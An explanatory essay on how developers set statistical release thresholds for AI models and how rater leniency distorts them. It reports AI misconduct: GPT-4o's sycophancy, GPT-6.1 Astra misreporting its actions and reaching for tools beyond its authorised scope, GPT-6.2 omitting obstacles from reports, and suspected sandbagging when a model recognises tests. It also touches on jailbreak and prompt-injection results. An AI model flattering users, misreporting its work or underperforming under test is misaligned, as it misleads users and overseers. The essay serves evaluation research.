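Here p is the observed share, n is the number of outputs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 200, the midpoint is 0.961 and the margin is 0.025, so the interval runs from about 93.6% to 98.6%. The lower bound falls short of the 95% rule even though the observed share meets it.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 94.6% to 99.4%. It is misleading when every answer passes, because its margin shrinks to zero. For 200 passes out of 200, it gives 100% to 100%, while the Wilson lower bound is 98.1%.

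A rule that says only "95%" leaves open which figure has to reach it. The choice has large effects with a sample of 200:

| True share of acceptable outputs | Chance of passing if the observed share must reach 95% | Chance of passing if the lower bound must reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 34% | 0.2% |
| 97% | 96% | 15% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Under the looser rule, a model that falls slightly short still passes a third of the time. The stricter rule requires 197 acceptable answers out of 200, and a model whose true share of acceptable answers is 97% fails it about 85% of the time. The looser rule is probably good enough for a fault in tone. If a fault would seriously harm users, it seems fairer to make the developer prove its case, which means using the lower bound, as the stricter rule does, and paying for more ratings. With about 460 rated outputs, an observed share of 97% is enough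 to pass the stricter rule. For a model with a true share of 97% to have a 90% chance of passing, the developer needs roughly 1,050.

Repeated attempts weaken the looser rule further. If a developer tests five versions in turn, each with a true share of 94%, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. The developer can release that version, although it is no better than any that failed.

The interval also assumes 200 independent answers. Suppose the developer instead collects ten answers to each of 20 prompts, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then carries as much information as about 71 independent answers (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the lower bound falls to 90%.

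The interval doesn't account for some errors. Lenient raters raise the 97% itself, and rating more outputs doesn't correct that. The choice of prompts also affects the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety test report released with the model, uses conversations that earlier models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A 95% threshold on such prompts is much stricter than 95% on everyday ones. The card also lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limit on its alignment results. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even a very large sample of test answers will overstate how well it behaves in use.

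### An average or the worst case

The share of acceptable outputs counts every failure equally. A developer could reasonably release the model if the six failures among the 200 answers are clumsy cover letters, but the 97% is weak evidence that the model is safe if one of those answers encourages a suicidal user.

An average can also hide failures concentrated in one subject. Suppose the 200 answers cover ten subjects, with 20 answers on each, and all six failures concern self-harm. The model scores 70% on self-harm and 100% on the other nine subjects. A rule that every subject must reach 95% would stop the release, but it needs far more ratings, because even 20 acceptable answers out of 20 give a lower bound of only 84%.

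Under a worst-case rule, the worst result determines the outcome. OpenAI's card for Astra reports one test this way, in which an automated attacker tries to obtain harmful help over several turns, adjusting its approach between them. If the attacker has n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, the card instead gives the model's average success rate, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

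Both averages look high, but they imply very different results against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting all of them would be:

| Average success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.23% | 68% | 2% | practically zero |
| 99.79% | 98% | 81% | 12% |

Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once will often fail again and an attacker can reuse one that works. The calculation still shows why an average is a poor basis for a decision when one success is enough to cause serious harm. Averages work better for harms that add up over many users, such as small factual errors.

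A worst-case rule has its own weakness, because its result depends on how thoroughly the developer tests. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, raters have an 18% chance of seeing at least one among 200 outputs and an 86% chance among 2,000. A developer that tests less is more likely to pass, so the rule has to fix the number and type of tests in advance. Even then, finding no dangerous output among 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

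Raters' mistakes also matter more under a worst-case rule. If a rater wrongly marks 1% of harmless outputs as dangerous, a set of 200 harmless outputs has an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm. With three raters for each output, a false alarm is almost certain. The developer therefore needs a second review of each alarm and must decide who can dismiss one. If the product team can do so alone, the strict rule may give little protection. It is sensible to apply an average rule to ordinary faults and a worst-case rule to a short list of serious ones, and to have people outside the product team review the alarms.

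### Comparison with the previous model

A developer that cannot justify any particular threshold may require only that the new model be no worse than the old one, but this is difficult to establish. Suppose raters accept 194 of 200 answers from the old model and 190 of 200 from the new one. The acceptance rate drops by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about six points to a gain of about two. If the developer blocks only statistically significant declines, the new model passes. Five such updates in a row could lower the share of acceptable answers from 97% to 87% without any single test blocking a release.

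A non-inferiority rule prevents this slide by reversing the burden of proof. The developer chooses the largest decline it will tolerate, say three points, and must show that the true decline is smaller. The new model in the example fails because the data are compatible with a six-point drop. To limit the total decline over several updates, the developer must also compare each new model with a fixed older version, not only the latest one. Astra's card includes a small example of the usual approach. On tests that combine text and images, OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that a decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. Chance could therefore explain the decline, but this result doesn't establish that the two models are equally safe.

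The choice of prompts can also favour the new model. If two models are equally good but have different weak spots, the new one will look much better on test prompts collected from the old one's known failures. OpenAI's card describes a set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would add prompts written to defeat the new model.

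Old scores are also an unsafe baseline. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so results in a new card generally should not be compared with those in previous ones. The same problem arises when a panel of human raters or its instructions change. The developer needs to have the same people judge the old and new models during the same period, preferably without knowing which model wrote each answer.

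Some comparisons involve users instead of paid raters. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. These signals measure whether people like the model, but a large majority may like a model that harms a few users.

### Expert and staff verdicts

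Some dangers are hard to express as a share of bad outputs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines levels such as High and Critical by what a model can do. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI explained that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

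Someone has to judge whether a model meets these conditions, including how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as well protected, because an average score can't settle this. OpenAI used both tests and experts. According to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox.

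One confirmed attack is strong evidence that the model has a dangerous ability, however many other attempts failed. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since the experts may have chosen the wrong target, given the model too little time or used poor tools. Averaging the experts' opinions would discard this difference. If four experts fail to get a dangerous result and a fifth succeeds, evaluators should normally conclude that the model has the ability.

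OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical and released it with stronger safeguards, so the verdict alone didn't determine whether the model would be released. The widely available version refuses advanced requests, such as producing a demonstration attack. An expert verdict of this kind determines which precautions the developer must take, and people must then judge whether those precautions are enough.

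Experts can also disagree with one another. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews the biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model. Two leading experts found the model weak overall at coming up with biological threats. The outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some declines. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would make the experts' low opinion of it misleading. That is a guess from the pattern of results, and the evaluators may just have tested different skills.

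The two experts probably had little influence on the outcome. OpenAI placed the model at High for biological and chemical risk despite their view. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations "used to assess" each level from "additional informational assessments", and according to the section numbers thezvi gives, the work of Sequitur Research and SecureBio is in the informational group. Two people are also too few to show how much expert opinion varies, although their reasons may still be valuable.

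OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. thezvi lists five tests, all tasks with measurable results. The model has to find out why a research experiment failed, write faster code for OpenAI's chips, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and enter a machine learning competition. thezvi thinks these tests give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with the general impressions of people who use the model at work.

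A staff survey can collect such impressions systematically. Suppose a developer asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 16 say no. Even if they were a random sample of informed users, as many as 17% of all such users could still say yes. More importantly, the survey measures opinion, while the developer wants to know whether the model can do the job. The 16 answers also aren't independent if the employees have used the model on similar projects and discussed it with each other. The employees may also have an interest in the answer.

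The wording of a survey question can decide the result. An employee might say that the model doubles their own output but could not replace a colleague, and a developer could present either answer as the finding. A single "yes" among 16 deserves a follow-up interview, because that employee may be the only one who gave the model a long, independent task. A developer that uses a survey as evidence for a release decision should publish the exact question, how it chose the respondents, how many declined, and how many positive answers would have changed the decision. Without that last number, readers cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

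### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of managers weighing conflicting human judgements is OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

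By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each, it typically tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April version included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of these changes was the new reward based on users' thumbs ratings, which OpenAI partly blames for the flattery.

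OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

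OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague warning, and they launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

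The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

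Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. The model praised a business plan to sell "shit on a stick". When one user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These individual reports don't show how common such replies were. The brief also cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so some of the problem may have come from the instructions rather than from training.

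The A/B tests were a weak check on flattery. OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the training reward and also used them as one of the measures in the tests. If training teaches a model to win approval by agreeing with people, a test that counts approval will record an improvement. The tests could still catch other problems, such as slow or useless answers. A more independent check would have asked raters who were not being flattered themselves whether the model should have agreed with the user.

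OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec, and explain the known limitations of updates, even small ones.

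In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had published only high-level descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. Georgetown Law also asked who approved the update and what performance threshold applied. In its account, OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch, which leaves both questions open.

### Whether the testers should have prevailed

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers. The failure proves that a model can behave harmfully despite good scores and satisfied test users. But one case can't show how often the testers are right, so it isn't enough evidence that their impressions should overrule ratings and user data.

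Finding that out would require the testers' verdicts on every update, including those that went well. OpenAI's account doesn't give their opinions of the other GPT-4o updates. If all of those had also felt slightly off to them, their April warning would have carried almost no information.

Suppose that one update in 20 is harmful, and that testers express unease about 80% of harmful updates and 30% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 40 harmful ones and 285 sound ones, so only about one objection in eight would be justified. Giving testers a veto would then make sense only if launching a harmful update did more than about seven times as much harm as holding back a sound one. If testers objected to just 5% of sound updates, nearly half of their objections would be justified, and the case for a veto would be much stronger. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to tell which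 of these two rates is closer to the real one.

Testers who disliked the new tone may have noticed a symptom of sycophancy, or they may have disliked something harmless and been right by luck. OpenAI now reads their comments as a hint of the problem, but it made that connection after learning what had gone wrong.

The case more clearly supports the narrower rule that an unexplained objection should lead to a specific test before launch. Testers could have described the replies that bothered them, and raters could then have compared how the old and new models responded to users who were plainly wrong or were seeking approval for a bad idea. Georgetown Law points out that public datasets for measuring sycophancy exist. Such a test would probably have delayed the launch by days. It would have been worthwhile even if most of the testers' objections were mistaken, because a short delay is a much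 smaller setback than a veto.

OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy to its release tests also has stronger support. The company knew about the risk and had written a rule against it but did not measure it before launch, which was a gap regardless of how accurate its testers had been. A developer that keeps testers' written predictions and compares them with what happens after each launch could eventually work out how much weight to give their impressions. The record would still be incomplete, because it would not include how unreleased models would have behaved with the public.

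### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal testing found the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done.

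The decision involved a trade-off. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had improved in some ways, including giving up less often on hard tasks. However, internal evaluations found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

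OpenAI's public explanations mention internal tests but not human ratings, and it is not public whether ratings played any part in the decision. NDTV Profit, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing. People may have rated the model's reports of its work, read examples picked out by an automated monitor, or noticed the problem while using the model. These are quite different kinds of evidence, and the published reports don't make clear which it was.

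It is also unclear how OpenAI reached the decision. Jain's "bar" suggests a threshold, the finding of more deception than before suggests a comparison, and the trade-off with other improvements suggests that managers weighed the evidence as a whole. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly said what its criteria meant. He called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

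OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's process in more detail than the 2025 account did and identifies the bodies involved more clearly. It divides a model's progress into research, use by employees and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The document does not specify when the advisory group must review a decision, or how much weight human judgements carry against test scores.

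OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after cancelling its predecessor (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the system card summary reproduced by thezvi, the new model had similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This problem resembles one of Jain's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1.

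The fault may have been milder in the released model, or OpenAI may have thought that better safeguards made up for it. Either would be a legitimate reason to treat the two models differently. But neither Jain's statement nor the summary gives a figure for the fault in both models, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or OpenAI applied a different one.

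## Leniency and central tendency

A model can meet a release threshold because its outputs are good or because its raters are lenient. Leniency raises the scores of all outputs, while central tendency raises the scores of weak outputs and lowers those of strong ones. Most research on the two biases studies supervisors and examiners rating people in workplaces and schools. Not all of it applies to AI, partly because raters of AI outputs don't have to face a person they have scored poorly.

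### Why raters avoid parts of the scale

Many people dislike giving bad marks. In *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort* (1993), 178 business students rated their group members on three projects and twice filled in a questionnaire about how uncomfortable they found appraising others. Leniency was stable, and the questionnaire scores predicted it. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) summarises an economic model by Prendergast and Topel in which a supervisor wants to be accurate but also cares about the employee, and so gives a biased rating. Raters become even more lenient when they know their score determines someone's bonus.

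A contractor who rates anonymous chatbot answers has less reason to be kind, but giving a low mark may still take more effort than giving a high one. If the contractor must explain every 1 or 2 in writing, or if each one leads to a review, giving a 3 is the quickest way to finish the task.

Vague labels make generous ratings easy to defend. "Exceeds expectations" depends on what the rater expected, and someone used to the chatbots of 2022 will be easier to impress than someone used to the latest models. Rilke and Sliwka point out that "exceptional" has no objective definition, so nobody can show that a particular rating on such a scale is wrong.

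Uncertainty leads to central tendency, and for a single output this can be quite rational. Suppose outputs of a certain kind deserve a 3 on average, and a rater's impressions are noisy but not biased. The best estimate of an output's quality is then

estimate = 3 + w × (impression − 3),

where w is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the rater's errors. If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5. A careful rater who thinks an answer looks like a 5 should then give it a 4, because some of the apparent excellence is probably error.

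These careful scores become misleading when the developer averages them. Suppose a new model's answers deserve 4.5 on average, but the rater still expects 3s and moves each score halfway back to 3. The model's average comes out at 3.75. Two hundred answers together leave little doubt that the model is much better than a 3, but the rater scores them one at a time and lowers each score. A rater who expects 4s would instead pull scores towards 4, and the marks for weak answers would look lenient. Rilke and Sliwka report that in experiments human ratings fit this kind of calculation quite well on average, although individual raters departed from it a good deal.

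The effect of fatigue depends on which answer takes the least thought. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The median time was two minutes per conversation, or nearly 12 hours for the whole set. For each conversation, raters answered 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a "no" meant they saw no problem. A tired rater who clicks "no" for every question is too lenient. On a five-point scale, the same rater might click 3 every time, which produces central tendency. The researchers discarded the work of 19 people, including some who had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

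Raters also spread their scores less when they see one output at a time. Rilke and Sliwka cite several psychological studies in which people gave more varied and more accurate ratings when they compared employees with one another. A rater who sees a good answer beside a mediocre one would have to ignore a visible difference to give both a 4. The rater can still be lenient, though, by giving the mediocre answer a 4 and the good one a 5.

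### Rating distributions in firms

In *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers*, Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel brought together personnel records from six large companies that they and other economists had analysed before. The table gives the percentage of ratings at each grade for the five groups of staff rated on a five-grade scale. The means are calculated from these percentages, with the grades numbered 1 to 5.

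| Firm and staff | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US service firm, managers, 1969–1988 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 4.13 |
| Fokker (Dutch aircraft maker), white-collar staff, 1987–1996 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 81.3 | 14.1 | 0.4 | 3.10 |
| Italian bank, male non-managers, 1990–1995 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 4.25 |
| European drug company, 2007–2011 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 39.7 | 6.9 | 3.51 |
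| European service firm, 2004–2009 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 7.7 | 3.60 |

Supervisors gave the lowest two grades in only 0.8% to 4.2% of cases. Having more grades to choose from didn't help much. At one company with an 18-point scale, 93% of supervisors' ratings fell on six of the points. Rilke and Sliwka describe the same pattern in a wider collection of studies, including a survey of 63 of the 100 largest US companies, and also find it in a language model's scores.

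The firms used the rest of the scale very differently. At Fokker, 81% of white-collar ratings were at the midpoint, while at the US service firm 82% were in the top two grades. The American managers were probably not that much better at their jobs. Frederiksen and colleagues also found that average ratings rose with experience in some firms and fell in others. They conclude that a rating is best read as a rank among similar colleagues in the same firm. A developer that hires two annotation companies should be equally wary of assuming that a 4 means the same thing at both.

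The ratings still contained information. In all six firms, people with higher ratings earned more and won more promotions, and people with lower ratings were more likely to leave. But the ratings may have caused some of these outcomes, which weakens this evidence. Fokker, for instance, based pay on ratings under strict rules.

### Competing definitions

Researchers don't agree on what counts as leniency. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles on rating quality from three psychology journals and found several incompatible definitions. Some articles defined leniency as giving higher ratings than a person's behaviour warrants, which assumes that somebody knows the true score. Others defined it as an average above the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the average person deserves a midpoint rating. Saal and colleagues remark that employers select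 and train their staff with the aim of raising average performance above that level.

The statistical tests differ too. The most common one in the articles compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. Another tested whether some raters gave higher scores than others, and a few researchers checked whether the scores piled up at one end of the scale. These tests can contradict each other. If half the raters average 4.5 and the other half 1.5, the overall average is 3, the midpoint, so the first test shows no leniency even though the two groups differ by three points. If every rater averages 4.5, the first test shows leniency but the second shows no difference between raters.

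In a study by Saal and colleagues, police sergeants rated their subordinates on an ordinary graphic scale and on a mixed standard scale, where the rater says whether a person is better than, as good as or worse than a series of described behaviours. The mixed standard scale showed less leniency when the researchers measured it by average ratings or by differences between raters, but the graphic scale showed less when they measured it by how skewed the scores were. A developer comparing two rating forms could therefore favour either one, depending on the statistic they chose.

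The term "central tendency" is also used inconsistently. Saal and colleagues recommend keeping it for scores that cluster around the midpoint, and calling any narrow cluster, wherever it lies, restriction of range. Fokker's white-collar ratings suggest central tendency by that rule, whereas a rater who gives almost everything a 5 shows only restriction of range. Rilke and Sliwka use the term more loosely, to include clustering one grade above the middle. The stricter usage is more helpful for release decisions because it separates clustering at 3, which can make a good model fail, from clustering at 5, which can make a bad one pass.

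The meaning of "severity" depends on which end of the scale is good. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), a rater with high severity is one with a high threshold for calling a comment hateful, though a content moderator would probably call that rater lenient.

Eckes describes two frames of reference that the measurement researchers Myford and Wolfe distinguish for judging raters. An internal frame compares a rater with other raters, and an external frame compares the rater with outside scores, such as marks agreed on by a group of experts. The internal frame is enough to find out whether a model happened to get raters who were more lenient than the others. Applying an absolute threshold requires the external frame, because raters can agree with each other and all be too lenient.

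### Telling leniency from good outputs

A high average rating is not by itself evidence of leniency. Firms hire selectively and lose some of their weakest employees, so most of those who remain may be satisfactory. AI developers similarly test a model many times before sending its outputs to raters for a release decision. If most of the outputs are good, an accurate rater will rarely use the bottom of the scale.

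The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to have raters score outputs that deserve low marks. Suppose two raters both average 4.4 on a new model's answers, and the developer slips in ten answers that experts have found seriously wrong. One rater gives these an average of 1.8 and the other 3.9. Only the first rater's high marks for the new model are believable. However, planted errors may be cruder than the ones a strong model makes, so a rater who catches them may still miss the model's errors.

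Two raters can give different scores without either being careless. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters of different severity should disagree about the same comment. Each rater's consistency matters more, because a consistent rater's severity can summarize that person's style well.

An independent measure of performance also helps. In *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017) studied a Scandinavian service company and found that supervisors varied widely in how they rated subordinates of similar quality. The supervisors who gave higher ratings also had teams that did better on objective measures, and Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange conclude that these supervisors got more out of their staff. Some of the higher ratings were therefore earned, and subtracting the whole difference as leniency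 would be unfair to those teams.

Contractors who rate finished outputs can't affect their quality, so this explanation doesn't apply to them, but it may apply to users. Someone who writes clear, detailed requests will get better answers and has good reason to click thumbs up more often. If a developer corrects for every difference between users' average ratings as though it were a difference in leniency, it would remove a real difference in quality.

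### The effect on thresholds

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs have a serious fault and raters overlook 40% of those faults. The raters then report a fault rate of 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. If the threshold for release is 95% of outputs without a serious fault, the model just meets it but appears to have two points to spare. The model would also pass a 97% threshold, which it should fail.

The sampling error also grows when raters miss faults. In the earlier example, where raters judged 194 of 200 outputs acceptable, the fault rate could be as high as 6.4%. If the raters missed 40% of the faults, that upper limit becomes 6.4% divided by 0.6, or nearly 11%.

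Using three raters instead of one helps only a little if the majority decides. If each rater independently misses 40% of faults, the majority still misses 35%. If a single objection is enough to mark an output as faulty, only 6% of faults get past all three raters, but false alarms become more common. Neither figure holds if the raters all miss the same subtle faults, which is likely when they were trained the same way.

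False alarms can also hide leniency. If t is the true fault rate, m the share of faults that raters miss and f the share of sound outputs that they wrongly reject, then

reported fault rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

If 5% of outputs are faulty, and raters miss 40% of the faulty outputs and reject 2% of the sound ones, they will report a fault rate of 4.9%. That is accurate enough to compare with a threshold. But among 1,000 outputs, the raters will have missed 20 of the 50 faulty ones and rejected 19 sound ones. The individual labels are much worse as training data, because nearly two in five of the rejected outputs were sound.

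Comparing two models removes some of the problem. If the old model has a fault rate of 10% and the new one 5%, raters who miss 40% of faults will report 6% and 3%, and the new model will correctly appear to have half as many. But a better model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Suppose raters miss 20% of the old model's faults and half of the new one's. If the true rates are 10% and 8%, raters will report 8% and 4%, and the developer would announce that faults had halved, although they had fallen by only a fifth.

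Leniency also compresses scores at the top of a five-point scale. A rater who adds one point wherever the scale allows gives outputs worth 3, 4 and 5 the scores 4, 5 and 5. The bias is then no longer a constant that cancels out when outputs are compared, and good and excellent outputs get the same score. No later adjustment can recover the difference between them from that rater's scores alone.

Central tendency can make a good model fail. If raters halve every distance from the midpoint of 3, a true quality of q becomes

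score = 3 + 0.5 × (q − 3).

If raters pull every score halfway toward the midpoint of 3 on a five-point scale, a model worth 4.5 scores 3.75 and misses a threshold of 4. Only a model worth a perfect 5 would reach that threshold. A model worth 1.5 scores 2.25 and clears a minimum of 2.

| True quality | Score with distances halved | Threshold of 4 | Minimum of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | rightly fails | wrongly passes |
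| 3.0 | 3.00 | rightly fails | rightly passes |
| 4.1 | 3.55 | wrongly fails | rightly passes |
| 4.5 | 3.75 | wrongly fails | rightly passes |

The gap between the last two models shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. If the random errors in the scores stay the same size, the developer needs about four times as many ratings to detect it. If the errors also shrink by half, the developer loses only the many small differences that disappear in rounding, because raters can usually give only whole numbers. In practice, the loss is probably between these two cases.

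Leniency and central tendency can also cancel at one level of quality. If raters halve each score's distance from the midpoint of 3 and then add half a point, a model whose true score is 4 still gets 4, but one that should get 2 gets 3, and one that should get 5 gets 4.5. If the release threshold is about 4, a developer that checked its raters only on outputs near that quality would think them accurate.

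### Severity among people who rate AI outputs

The DICES study is unusually useful for measuring leniency because every rater judged every conversation. When raters see different outputs, a rater's high average may only mean that they saw better outputs. Aroyo and colleagues kept 104 raters, so each of the 350 conversations has 104 ratings, while most projects collect three to five. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

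Trust and safety experts had also labelled each conversation, with one expert giving a label and a panel of five checking it. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse, so the experts' share of unsafe conversations was about 26 percentage points higher. The researchers had aimed for a sample in which about half the conversations were labelled unsafe. If the experts' labels matched that target, the crowd's majority missed roughly three in five of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

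That would be a much higher miss rate than the 40% in the worked example, but it doesn't measure how lenient the individual raters were, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters found unsafe could still count as safe. The experts also write the guidelines for raters and know company policy far better than a member of the public. They may be right about the policy, or more cautious than the people the policy is meant to protect.

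The scoring rule worked in the opposite direction, because a single "yes" to any of the 16 questions made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Someone who clicked "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions would mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe. A rater's apparent severity therefore depends partly on the number of questions on the form, so a developer can't compare fault rates from a short form and a long one.

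Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from the same ratings. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The groups are small, and the researchers picked the conversation to illustrate their point, so the gap is weak evidence about the average conversation.

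A small panel's verdict can depend heavily on who is on it. If three raters each have a 36% chance of objecting, the majority will call the reply unsafe about 30% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, the majority will do so about 78% of the time. It would be misleading to call either group lenient or severe, since Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters' reactions reflect a history of racial violence. For the same reason, Aroyo and colleagues write about diversity among raters instead of bias.

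In a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India, Homan and colleagues found that more harmful content affected the ratings of every ethnic group, but most strongly those of Indigenous and South Asian raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the result for that group needs confirming. The team had also excluded 31 people as unreliable. It flagged raters using signs that included unusually frequent disagreement with others, then checked each case by hand. Such a filter catches careless raters, but it can also remove the most severe and most lenient ones and make the rest look more alike than the original pool.

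People who rate translations also differ in how they use a scale. For several years, the organisers of WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation systems, had people score translations from 0 to 100. They then adjusted each score by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. A 70 therefore counted as above average from someone who averaged 60 but below average from someone who averaged 80. This adjustment makes it easier to rank systems fairly, but it removes the absolute level, so a developer could not use the adjusted scores to decide whether translations are good enough to release.

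### Changes over time

A rater's severity may change over time. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the usual statistical models of raters ignore the order of the ratings. Learning, fatigue and adaptation can change how well a rater tells good from bad as the work goes on. A score may also depend on the previous item, because raters compare the two without meaning to.

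One part of the statistical model lets each rating depend on the quality of the item the rater judged just before, and another lets the rater's ability to separate good from bad change gradually over the sequence. Both effects differ from drift in severity, in which all of a rater's scores move up or down. Drift in severity shifts an AI model's average score, while a loss of discrimination makes all the AI models look alike. The effect of the previous item can favour one AI model if its answers always follow a weaker model's. Showing the answers in random order prevents this.

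A rater's standard can also shift when the mix of outputs changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to say whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people started to count milder cases as threatening or unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

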